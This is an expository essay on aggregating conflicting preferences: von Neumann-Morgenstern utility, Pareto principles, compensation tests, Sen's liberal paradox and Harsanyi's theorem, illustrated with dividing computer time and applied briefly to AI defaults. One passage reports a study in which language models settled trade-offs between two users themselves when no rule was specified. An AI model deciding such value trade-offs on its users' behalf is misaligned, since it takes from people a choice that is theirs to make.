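# Aggregating Conflicting Values: The Pareto Principle, Utilitarian Sums and Bargaining Solutions

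## Preferences, utilities and the set of possible compromises

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning the separate preferences of several people into one decision for all of them. A couple choosing a restaurant faces it, and so does a company that trains a single AI model for millions of users who disagree about how the model should behave. When their preferences conflict, the group needs a rule for deciding, and different rules give different answers even if everybody reports their preferences honestly and in full.

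Three families of rule dominate the theory. The Pareto principle ranks one option above another if everyone finds it at least as good and someone finds it better, but it doesn't rank options over which people's preferences conflict. The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's utility, a number for how well each person does by their own standards, and accepts a loss for some when others gain more. Bargaining solutions start from what each party would have without an agreement and divide the gains beyond that. All three require a numerical description of what each person wants and a set of outcomes the group can reach.

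### Numbers for one person's preferences

A preference ordering ranks options from worst to best, with ties allowed. Theorists usually require it to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever the person finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, they also find C at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats completeness as more doubtful than transitivity, because it is far from clear that anyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. A practical argument for transitivity is that a person who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would trade A for B, B for C, and then pay to get A back, ending up with the same option and less money.

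An ordering doesn't show how much someone prefers one option to another. Somebody who likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam may think Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff, or barely better than Amsterdam, and the ordering is the same in both cases. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern measured these differences using lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. We can offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, then adjust the chance until the two look equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This is also the expected value of the lottery, 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

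A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is just as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome does not change the preference between them.

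People break the independence condition fairly reliably. In an example adapted from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so no utility numbers fit both choices. Decision theorists still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake. Either way, the theory's utilities describe somewhat idealised people.

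The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If we multiply the traveller's utilities by ten, Amsterdam is 0, Bangkok 7.5 and Cardiff 10. A lottery with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam is worth 0.8 against Bangkok's 0.75 on the old scale, and 8 against 7.5 on the new one, so the traveller takes the lottery in both cases. If the chance of Cardiff falls to 70%, the traveller takes Bangkok in both cases, since 0.7 is less than 0.75 and 7 is less than 7.5. The same is true of any choice between lotteries, because every expected utility is multiplied by the same number. Adding a constant doesn't change any choices either. In general, if u represents somebody's preferences over lotteries, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

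So a person whose numbers run up to 10 doesn't necessarily want Cardiff more than a person whose numbers stop at 1. Two travellers could even agree on every lottery while one longs for Cardiff and the other thinks it the least bad of three dull places. An interpersonal comparison, a judgement of whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss, therefore needs some basis beyond their choices.

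### Options as points

With two people, every option has a utility for each person, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane called utility space, with the first person's utility on the horizontal axis and the second person's on the vertical axis. The mathematician John Nash used this space to set up the theory of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined Bill and Jack, who own a few small objects and have no money. Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack, and Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If they swap, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3, so the deal is the point (8, 3). If they swapped Bill's ball for Jack's knife, Bill would gain 4 and Jack would lose 1, so Jack would refuse that deal, which is the point (4, −1).

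Not trading is also a point, and Nash used it as the fallback, or disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, he placed each person's zero there, so that every coordinate measures a gain or loss relative to no deal. The unit remained arbitrary. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) describes the classical problem using only a set S of utility pairs that the parties can reach and a single point s for the status quo, leaving out everything else about the situation, including who owns the book.

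Theorists usually assume that the feasible set, the set of reachable points, is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays within the set. Lotteries justify this assumption. Suppose two people want to run a job on a machine that can take only one job, and each gives utility 1 to running their own and 0 to being left out. The only efficient options are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If they toss a fair coin for it, each has an expected utility of 1/2, which gives the point (1/2, 1/2), halfway along the line between those options. A coin with a 70% chance of favouring the first person gives (0.7, 0.3). Because the utility of a lottery is an expected value, a lottery between two options always lies on the straight line between them, at a point determined by the probabilities. The feasible set is therefore convex if the parties are willing to let chance decide and to abide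 by the result.

A change from a stated starting point is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. On a graph, it forms the upper-right edge of the feasible set. In the coin-toss case, it is the whole line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

### Dividing one unit of computing time

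Suppose two people, A and B, have one unit of computer time to divide. A gets an amount x and has utility x. B gets the rest and has utility √(1 − x). Each person's utility is 0 for no time and 1 for all of it. If A and B can't agree, neither gets any time, so the fallback is (0, 0).

The square root describes how B values lotteries. B values a guaranteed quarter of the machine as much as a coin toss for the whole of it, since √0.25 = 0.5. A would need a guaranteed half to value it as much as that coin toss. B is therefore more averse to risk than A, or equivalently, B's first minutes on the machine matter much more to B than later ones.

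If they use all the time, these are some of the points they can reach:

| A's time | B's time | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.7 |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.4 |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These points and the points between them form the Pareto frontier, a curve that bulges outward from the fallback. Lotteries don't extend the frontier. A coin toss for the whole machine gives A and B 0.5 each, while an even split gives A the same 0.5 and B about 0.71.

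Suppose that A and B each use the machine a quarter of the time and it stands idle for the other half. Their utilities are then (0.25, 0.5). Giving the idle half to A moves them to (0.75, 0.5), giving it to B moves them to about (0.25, 0.87), and some ways of splitting it, such as the one that yields (0.51, 0.7), make both better off. Each of these changes is a Pareto improvement, and neither person has any reason to object to it. A and B therefore agree that idle time is waste, but they rank the outcomes on the frontier in exactly opposite orders, since A prefers each row of the table to the one above it and B prefers each row to the one below it. The remaining questions are which rule should pick a point on the frontier and what would justify that rule to the person who does worse under it.

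Identifying the frontier doesn't determine which option on it to choose. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this point about AI designers who hope to avoid ranking values by having a system keep a whole frontier of options. When the system acts, it must still take one of them, and it can do so only through a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break, or a human decision each time. Richer data don't determine the choice either. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models 1,200 cases in which two users had rated the same five options and two standard rules disagreed about the winner. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. When the prompt asked for a joint recommendation without specifying a rule, the models settled the trade-off between the users themselves, picking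 a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users reserved the trade-off for themselves, the models almost never picked an option and instead asked how to combine the ratings. All three models could apply either rule perfectly when told to, but when the choice was left to them, they differed in which rule's winner they tended to pick.

### Interests, moral values and facts

A and B have a conflict of interests. Each wants more of the scarce computing time for their own use, though they may well share every moral conviction and every belief about how the machine works. More computing time would ease the conflict or, if there were enough, end it.

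Conflicts over moral values are about how things should be for everyone, and extra resources may not resolve them. Shared AI systems provide many examples. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded 1,500 free-text answers from people in 75 countries about how a language model should behave. About 11% mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a model will say or help with. Of those, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often as censorship, while the rest were mixed or unclear. Another 15% mentioned whether a model should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. The answers are short and offhand, and they concern older chatbots, since they come from PRISM, a survey that *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) dates to late 2023. Two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately, but a split of this kind is hard to attribute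 to noise in the coding, because respondents on each side gave reasons.

A single default can't satisfy people who want opposite things from a model. In OpenAI's *CoVal* project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate and write criteria for answers to contested questions. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. OpenAI accepts that no one set of behaviours will likely ever suit everybody and lets users personalise its models, but adds that the defaults are powerful. Current defaults may also be more one-sided than human opinion. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) examines value conflicts in which human majorities range from 52% to 74%. In the conflicts where leading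 models favour the majority position, they do so in 87% to 99% of trials.

People can also want the same outcome and disagree about the facts. Two voters who both want less poverty may split over a universal basic income because one expects it to make many people stop working and the other expects hardly anyone to. Their utilities for the possible results could be identical while their probabilities differ. Evidence might in principle bring them together, which it wouldn't do for A and B. As Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, economists speak of "risk" when everyone uses the same probabilities, as at a roulette table, and of "uncertainty" when each person typically has their own, as at a horse race.

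Actual disputes mix interests, principles and beliefs about facts. A novelist who objects to guardrails because a model keeps flagging her fiction has an interest at stake, and she may also hold a principle about free expression or believe that the guardrails prevent no harm. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that some value conflicts are partly about which facts matter, so an appeal to the facts can't settle them. A utility number records none of these differences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the standard approach for this reason in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values may not trade off on any common scale, so a single number for each outcome can misdescribe one person's preferences even before anyone tries to combine them with another's.

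## What the Pareto principle says and where it is silent

The Pareto principle requires a group's ranking to follow its members' agreements, such as A and B's shared view that idle computer time is a waste. It has a weak and a strong version, and a companion condition covers ties.

Pareto indifference requires that if everyone finds two options equally good, the group ranks them equally. Weak Pareto requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher. Strong Pareto also covers cases in which some people prefer one option and the rest are indifferent. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) define it as requiring that if everyone finds x at least as good as y, the group ranks x at least as high as y, and if someone also prefers x, the group ranks x strictly higher.

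If A and B split the idle half of the machine so that both gain, weak Pareto is enough to rank the result higher. If A gets the whole idle half and B is as well off as before, we need strong Pareto to rank the result higher. Strong Pareto in this form also implies Pareto indifference, because if everyone finds x and y equally good, x must rank at least as high as y and y at least as high as x.

Pareto indifference excludes many considerations from the group's ranking. Suppose two outcomes give everyone the same utility, but somebody has broken a promise in one of them. The group must rank them equally, so the broken promise can't count against an outcome unless it affects how somebody ranks that outcome.

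The case for following a group's unanimous preferences is that nobody then has a complaint. This case is weaker if people agree only because they hold conflicting beliefs about what will happen. Mongin and Pivato therefore distinguish unanimity before the uncertainty resolves from unanimity afterwards.

### Unanimity, efficiency and vetoes

People use Pareto's name for three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the group's ranking must respect unanimity. The second is that the group's choice must be efficient, meaning that it lies on the Pareto frontier. The third, which we can call the no-loss rule, is that no change may leave anyone worse off than at a given starting point.

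Respect for unanimity implies efficiency if the group picks the option at the top of its ranking. If a Pareto improvement on that option were available, the group would have ranked the improvement higher and picked it. Neither respect for unanimity nor efficiency implies the no-loss rule. Hicks (1939) made this point in a footnote in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. From a wasteful starting point, a society can reach several efficient outcomes without harming anyone, because it can divide the extra wealth in different ways. Many other efficient outcomes would leave somebody worse off than at the start, but Hicks called them "optimum positions all the same".

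A utilitarian sum respects unanimity as long as every person's weight is positive. Write uᵢ for person i's utility and wᵢ for their weight. The difference between the sums for x and y is

w₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + w₂[u₂(x) − u₂(y)] + … + wₙ[uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)].

If x is a Pareto improvement on y, none of the terms is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum ranks x above y. The feasible outcome with the highest sum must then be efficient, since any improvement on it would have a higher sum still. The weights do have to be positive. If A's weight were zero, giving the idle half of the machine to A would leave the sum unchanged, which breaks strong Pareto. (Harsanyi's theorem runs in the other direction, from unanimity and rational group preferences to a weighted sum.)

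For A and B, the sum x + √(1 − x) is highest when A gets three quarters of the time. That gives (0.75, 0.5), a total of 1.25. Let's grant for the moment that a unit of A's utility counts the same as a unit of B's. Whether the choice of this point takes anything away from anyone depends on where the two of them start:

| Starting point | Utilities at the start | A's change | B's change |
|---|---|---|---|
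| No agreement | (0, 0) | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Half the time idle | (0.25, 0.5) | +0.5 | 0 |
| A has 51% of the time | (0.51, 0.7) | +0.24 | −0.2 |
| A has 84% of the time | (0.84, 0.4) | −0.09 | +0.1 |

The utilitarian choice satisfies all three claims from either of the first two starting points. If we start from the third, B loses and can block the change under the no-loss rule. If we start from the fourth, A can block it. The sum satisfies unanimity and (0.75, 0.5) is efficient whatever the starting point. Somebody who objects that redistribution "violates Pareto" must therefore mean the no-loss rule, and the dispute is about whether people have a veto and from which starting point. That starting point needs a separate defence, because unanimity and efficiency do not determine who should hold what at the outset.

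The no-loss rule is also very restrictive in practice. Hicks observed that under private enterprise, any ordinary change in economic policy changes prices, and any price change helps one side of a market and hurts the other. If everyone who lost had a veto, no simple economic reform would pass.

### Where the principle gives no ranking

A and B rank the points on their frontier in opposite orders, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank any of those points above another, even at the ends of the frontier. Efficiency rules out waste but allows very unequal distributions. At (1, 0), for example, A has the whole machine and B has nothing, and the outcome is efficient because any time given to B must come from A.

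The principle also does not rank every efficient outcome above every wasteful one. Half the machine stands idle at (0.25, 0.5), while (1, 0) is efficient. But B prefers the first and A prefers the second, so the principle does not rank them. Calling an outcome efficient means only that no Pareto improvement on it was available.

We can't treat all the options that the Pareto principle leaves unranked as ties. The principle doesn't rank (1, 0) against (0.25, 0.5) or (0.75, 0.5), so (1, 0) would tie with both. Two options that tie with a third should also tie with each other, but (0.75, 0.5) is a Pareto improvement on (0.25, 0.5).

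Unanimity becomes less likely as a group grows. Suppose each person independently has a 95% chance of preferring a proposal to the status quo. The probability that everyone prefers it is about 36% in a group of 20 and about 0.6% in a group of 100. Real preferences aren't independent, but a change that affects millions of people will nearly always make some of them worse off. The Pareto principle can't determine whether an AI model should have a default that some users want and others reject.

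### Compensation that nobody has to pay

In the 1930s many economists wanted to judge policies without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks likened people's preference scales to thermometers that work on different principles. He argued that adding up the readings requires weights, and that equal weights are only one possible choice. He proposed instead to ask whether the people who gain from a change could compensate those who lose and still be better off, an idea he credited to Nicholas Kaldor.

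*Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, recounts Kaldor's example, the 1846 repeal of the English Corn Laws, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. Suppose the landowners would need £100 to be as well off as before and the consumers would pay up to £150 for the repeal. A payment of £120 would leave both groups better off, so the repeal passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Kaldor left it to politics to decide whether anyone should actually make the payment. If nobody does, the landowners are worse off. The test therefore allows changes that the no-loss rule forbids, and it ranks outcomes that people disagree about, which the Pareto principle does not do.

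Hicks was uneasy about this. He wrote that economic progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims", and he urged economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation. But he didn't think compensation was always due, since whether to compensate was a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict.

The economist Tibor Scitovsky found a logical problem in 1941: each of two states can pass the test against the other. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give a small example that they take from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Mr 1 and Ms 2 consume wheat and cotton, and both would rather have one unit of each than two units of either. A project would change what they have as follows:

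| State | Mr 1 | Ms 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 2 wheat | 1 cotton |
| After the project | 1 wheat | 2 cotton |
| After, if Ms 2 gave up 1 cotton | 1 wheat, 1 cotton | 1 cotton |
| Before, if Mr 1 gave up 1 wheat | 1 wheat | 1 wheat, 1 cotton |

The project hurts Mr 1 and helps Ms 2, but it passes the compensation test because she could give him one of her two units of cotton. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to his original two units of wheat, and she would be back to the one unit of cotton she started with.

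Now suppose the project has gone ahead without any payment and somebody proposes to undo it. That would hurt Ms 2 and help Mr 1. Back in the original state, he could give her one of his two units of wheat. She would then have one unit of each good, which she prefers to two units of cotton, and he would have one unit of wheat, as he does after the project, so undoing the project also passes the test.

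The reversal arises because the test compares the actual distribution in one state with every possible distribution in the other. Both actual distributions here are poor, since each person has only one kind of good, and the test allows trade to correct this only in the alternative state. Scitovsky proposed requiring that a change pass the test and that its reversal fail. *Why the Kaldor-Hicks criterion can be non-transitive* points out that this two-sided version can still violate transitivity. Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter criterion, under which the new state must allow an improvement on every distribution of utility possible in the old one, so that the new frontier lies entirely outside the old. This removes the dependence on the starting distribution, but it again leaves many policies unranked.

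How much this matters for policy is in dispute. Just and colleagues note that reversals don't occur if the compensation is paid. They originally claimed that, with fixed production possibilities, reversals also require an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they get richer. They withdrew that claim in an erratum, *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2013), which shows a reversal without any inferior good. They still expect reversals to be very rare, because the two people's tastes would have to respond to income in roughly opposite ways, with one person's luxury the other's necessity. That seems a fair defence against the paradox, but it doesn't help losers who aren't compensated.

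Two further objections don't depend on reversals. Lozada (2021) shows that in an economy with production, a change that increases the total amount of goods passes Kaldor's test even if it makes everyone worse off. This can happen if there is more wheat and more cotton, but each goes mostly to the people who want it least. Some other distribution of the goods could make everyone better off, which is all the test requires. A change that everyone opposes can therefore pass Kaldor's test, also called the "potential Pareto improvement" test, even though this violates even weak Pareto.

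Ellerman (2023) argues that the line between efficiency and distribution depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a ticket is worth $10 to its owner and $20 to a buyer, who pays $15 for it. Measured in dollars, handing over the ticket creates a gain of $10, and the payment cancels out because one person loses $15 and the other gains $15. An analyst would call the handover the efficient part and the payment mere redistribution. Measured in tickets, the handover cancels out and the payment creates the gain, because the $15 is worth three quarters of a ticket to the buyer and one and a half tickets to the seller. An analyst who recommends only the "efficient" part would therefore have the seller give away the ticket when measuring in dollars, and the buyer give away the money when measuring in tickets. The two transfers are a Pareto improvement only when made together, since either one alone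 leaves someone worse off.

### Sen's liberal paradox

The Kaldor-Hicks test is an attempt to extend the Pareto principle to cases in which people disagree. The economist Amartya Sen criticized the principle even when everyone agrees, where it seems hardest to dispute. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he started from the familiar complaint that majority rule is illiberal because it lets other people decide matters that are properly one's own, and showed that unanimity can be illiberal too.

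His example has two people, known as Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either of them can read it, or nobody can. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd be exposed to it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy Prude's having to read it even more. Their preferences are:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
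| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose we accept that whether a person reads a book is that person's own business. Then Prude should decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers that nobody read it. Lewd should decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it. Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by weak Pareto the group prefers that too.

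The group therefore ranks nobody reading the book above Prude reading it, Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. Econlib, an online economics library, describes the same cycle. Any outcome the group picks violates either one person's right or the group's unanimous preference.

The theorem behind the example assumes only a very weak form of liberalism, in which at least two people each have at least one pair of options over which their own preference settles the group's ranking. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy both this condition and weak Pareto for every possible set of preferences while always leaving the group with a best option. A set of slides that shares his title, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), gives a version with a still weaker condition, under which each person's preference has to settle the ranking of a pair in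 only one direction.

A cycle can also arise when the two people's rights concern different matters. Suppose the first person decides between x and y, and the second between z and w. The first ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's right puts x above y, and the second's puts z above w. Both prefer y to z and w to x. The group must then rank x above y, y above z, z above w and w above x.

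Many replies treat rights as something people can waive. If Prude insists on leaving the book alone, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude does better to waive his right and read it himself in return for Lewd's promise not to. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a passage that presents the result as an agreement of this kind. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out a formal rule under which a person's right lapses if using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome that person likes no better than the one they were trying to avoid. Under this rule, Prude's right lapses but Lewd's doesn't, so Prude reads the book.

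This reply is convincing if the two actually make such a deal. But people can prefer an outcome without agreeing to give up a right to get it, and Prude may think that nobody should bargain over what other people read. The deal is also hard to enforce. Once Lewd has promised not to touch the book, Prude would rather leave it closed, so somebody has to check that Prude is reading it, which seems illiberal. Waivers also may not remove the conflict in general. Zamora Bonilla, looking back on the paradox after fifty years, reports a 2019 proof by Hun Chung that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle again under more sophisticated assumptions.

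Another response is to discount preferences about other people's lives. Without Prude's wish to protect Lewd and Lewd's wish to corrupt Prude, all that remains is that Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does. Lewd then reads it, and the cycle disappears. But by their full preferences, both would rather Prude had read it. This response therefore gives up the Pareto principle as a rule about everything people want and keeps it only for their preferences about their own lives.

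Somebody then has to decide which preferences count. Lewd's wish to corrupt his neighbour is easy to discount. A wish that strangers not suffer is also a preference about other people's lives, but it is much harder to discount. Many demands on AI models are preferences about other people too. A user may want guardrails because of what other users might ask, even if he never intends to ask for anything the guardrails would block. If designers discounted every such preference, they would settle much of the disagreement about guardrails in favour of the people who don't want them.

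A different approach, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, reconciles the Pareto principle with rights by applying it to the choice of a code of rights instead of to each separate outcome. People choose a code that is good for everyone, and individuals are then free to act within it. Lewd may read the book even though both would prefer another outcome on this occasion, because a code that overrode rights in every such case could be worse for everybody.

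### Can a policy test count anything besides welfare?

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell derived a much broader conflict from the same principle. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2004) restates a result they published in 2001. A method of assessment is welfarist if its ranking of outcomes depends only on individuals' utilities. The result covers any method that is not welfarist, gives every complete description of the world a score, and satisfies a continuity condition for one good. Any such method will sometimes score one state above another that everyone prefers.

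If a method isn't welfarist, there must be two states that it scores differently even though each person has the same utility in both. If everyone in the lower-scoring state gets a tiny amount more of some good that they all want, they are all better off there than in the other state. But by continuity, a small enough increase in the good changes the score only slightly, so the state that everyone prefers still has the lower score, which violates weak Pareto.

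A method might add up people's utilities and then add one point if the courts hold fair trials. If both people in a two-person society have a utility of 5 whether or not trials are fair, the fair state scores 11 and the unfair one 10. If both people's utilities in the unfair state rise to 5.2, its score rises only to 10.4, so the method still ranks the fair state higher, although both people prefer the unfair one. Their utilities already include any distaste they have for unfair trials, so the extra point represents the value of fairness beyond what anyone wants.

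One way to give fairness some weight without violating weak Pareto is to give up continuity. A method could rank states by total utility and use fairness only to break ties. Even a tiny gain for everyone would then outweigh fairness, so weak Pareto would hold. But hardly anyone who cares about fair trials thinks they matter only when the totals are exactly equal.

Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected that the result isn't fully general because it depends on two assumptions they considered strong: transitivity, and an independence condition that limits the information a comparison may use. Without transitivity, a rule can give weight to fairness and never go against a unanimous preference. One such rule follows unanimous preferences wherever they exist. If people disagree, it prefers fair trials to unfair ones, and if that doesn't decide the matter, it prefers the higher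 total utility. This rule violates transitivity because its rankings can form a cycle. Given a fair state with utilities (5, 5) and two unfair states with (5.2, 5.2) and (7, 4), it ranks (5.2, 5.2) above (5, 5) by unanimity, (5, 5) above (7, 4) because trials are fair, and (7, 4) above (5.2, 5.2) because the total is higher.

Kaplow and Shavell answered that the objection was irrelevant to their article's main point because, even on the objection's terms, a particular society that uses a non-welfarist principle may still face the conflict. They seem to be right on that narrower point. Their result shows that three claims can't all hold: fairness has independent weight, small gains can't always outweigh it, and the group always respects unanimity. But it doesn't establish that fairness is the one to give up. Someone who thinks a fair trial is worth more than 0.2 units of utility for each person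 can accept the proof and reject weak Pareto in that case. Sen had likewise kept the rights in his own paradox and treated it as a reason to doubt that the Pareto principle holds universally.

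## Harsanyi's theorem: from unanimity to a weighted sum

The Pareto principle doesn't rank the points on A and B's frontier, so anyone who wants a complete ranking has to add something to it. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi added lotteries. He assumed that a group's ranking respects its members' unanimous judgements about lotteries as well as about outcomes that are certain, and that the members and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility. He proved from this that the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Utilitarians had long favoured such sums, but *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took the adding up for granted when they argued for utilitarianism.

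### The premises and the weights

We start with a set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Each member's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, so person i has a utility function uᵢ. The group's ranking satisfies the same conditions, so the group has a utility function too, which we can call W. Finally, the group's ranking satisfies Pareto indifference, applied to lotteries. It follows that there are weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery,

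W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where W and each uᵢ stand for expected utilities. The constant doesn't affect the ranking.

These premises don't make the weights positive. A group that wished B well and A ill, with W = u_B − u_A, would also rank two lotteries equally whenever A and B both found them equally good. Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only Pareto indifference, though he suggested adding a stronger condition in a footnote. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists what each version of the Pareto principle implies:

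| Condition on the group's ranking of lotteries | Weights |
|---|---|
| If everyone finds p and q equally good, the group ranks them equally | Any sign |
| If everyone finds p at least as good as q, the group ranks p at least as high | Zero or positive |
| If, in addition, someone prefers p, the group ranks p strictly higher (strong Pareto) | Positive |

Strong Pareto guarantees that some set of positive weights fits the group's ranking, but other sets may fit it too. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give an example in which person C's utility always equals the sum of A's and B's. If the group ranks options by W = u_A + u_B + u_C, then W also equals 3u_A + 3u_B − u_C, so weights of 3, 3 and −1 give the same ranking as equal positive weights.

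The independent prospects condition rules this out. It requires that, for each person, there are two lotteries that everyone else finds equally good but that person does not. The weights are then unique, except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number. A and B meet the condition because giving idle computer time to one of them leaves the other's utility unchanged, but C doesn't because C's utility can't change unless A's or B's does.

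### Why the group has to add

The proof is short if we represent each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the members' expected utilities. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, by d'Aspremont and Mongin, gives a proof along these lines. Two lotteries at the same point are equally good for everyone, so by Pareto indifference the group ranks them equally. W therefore depends only on the point, and we can write it as a function f of the members' expected utilities.

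Suppose we toss a fair coin to decide which of two lotteries the group will face. The toss lies at the midpoint of the line between them. The group obeys expected utility, so the value of f at the midpoint is halfway between its values at the two ends. The same reasoning works for any odds, so f changes at a constant rate along every straight line in the feasible set. The graph of such a function of two utilities is a plane, and the formula for a plane is a weighted sum plus a constant.

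We can check this for A and B. Let the group's utility be 0 if nobody gets any time, w_A if A gets the whole machine, and w_B if B does. To find the group's utility for (0.75, 0.5), we can compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint toss | (0.75, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Separate toss | (0.75, 0) | (0, 0.5) |

Both tosses give A an expected utility of 0.375 and B an expected utility of 0.25, so the group must rank them equally. This means f(0.75, 0.5) = f(0.75, 0) + f(0, 0.5). For both people, (0.75, 0) is as good as a 75% chance that A gets the whole machine and a 25% chance that nobody gets any time, so its value to the group is 0.75w_A. By the same argument, (0, 0.5) is worth 0.5w_B. The group's utility for (0.75, 0.5) is therefore 0.75w_A + 0.5w_B.

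Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with this pair of tosses, using fruit instead of computer time. Their proof assumes that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for the other people. This holds in our example because either person can use their share while the rest of the machine is idle. They note that Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. Later authors proved the theorem without the assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

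Multiplying utilities instead of adding them would violate the premises. Suppose the group scored each lottery by the product of A's and B's expected utilities. It would give 0 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0.25 to a coin toss between them. The group would then prefer the coin toss to either outcome, but expected utility theory requires it to be indifferent because it ranks the two outcomes equally.

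### Every efficient point has its weights

For any given weights, the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line in utility space. A higher sum means a line further out, and the best feasible outcome is on the furthest line that still touches the feasible set. If A's weight is 1 and B's is r, the sum on A and B's frontier is x + r√(1 − x). Giving A a little more time raises A's part of the sum at a rate of 1 and lowers B's part at a rate of r/(2√(1 − x)). These rates balance when √(1 − x) = r/2, so B's utility at the best point is half of r:

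| B's weight, if A's is 1 | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Equal weights give (0.75, 0.5), as before. If B's weight is twice A's or more, B gets the whole machine.

Other weights would pick out the points between these rows. In general, if the feasible set is convex, we can draw a straight line through any efficient point with the whole feasible set on one side. The slope of that line gives weights for which no feasible point has a higher weighted sum than that point. Some points need a weight of zero. For example, (1, 0) needs a weight of zero on B, because B's first minutes on the machine raise B's utility so steeply that maximizing the sum with any positive weight on B would give B some time.

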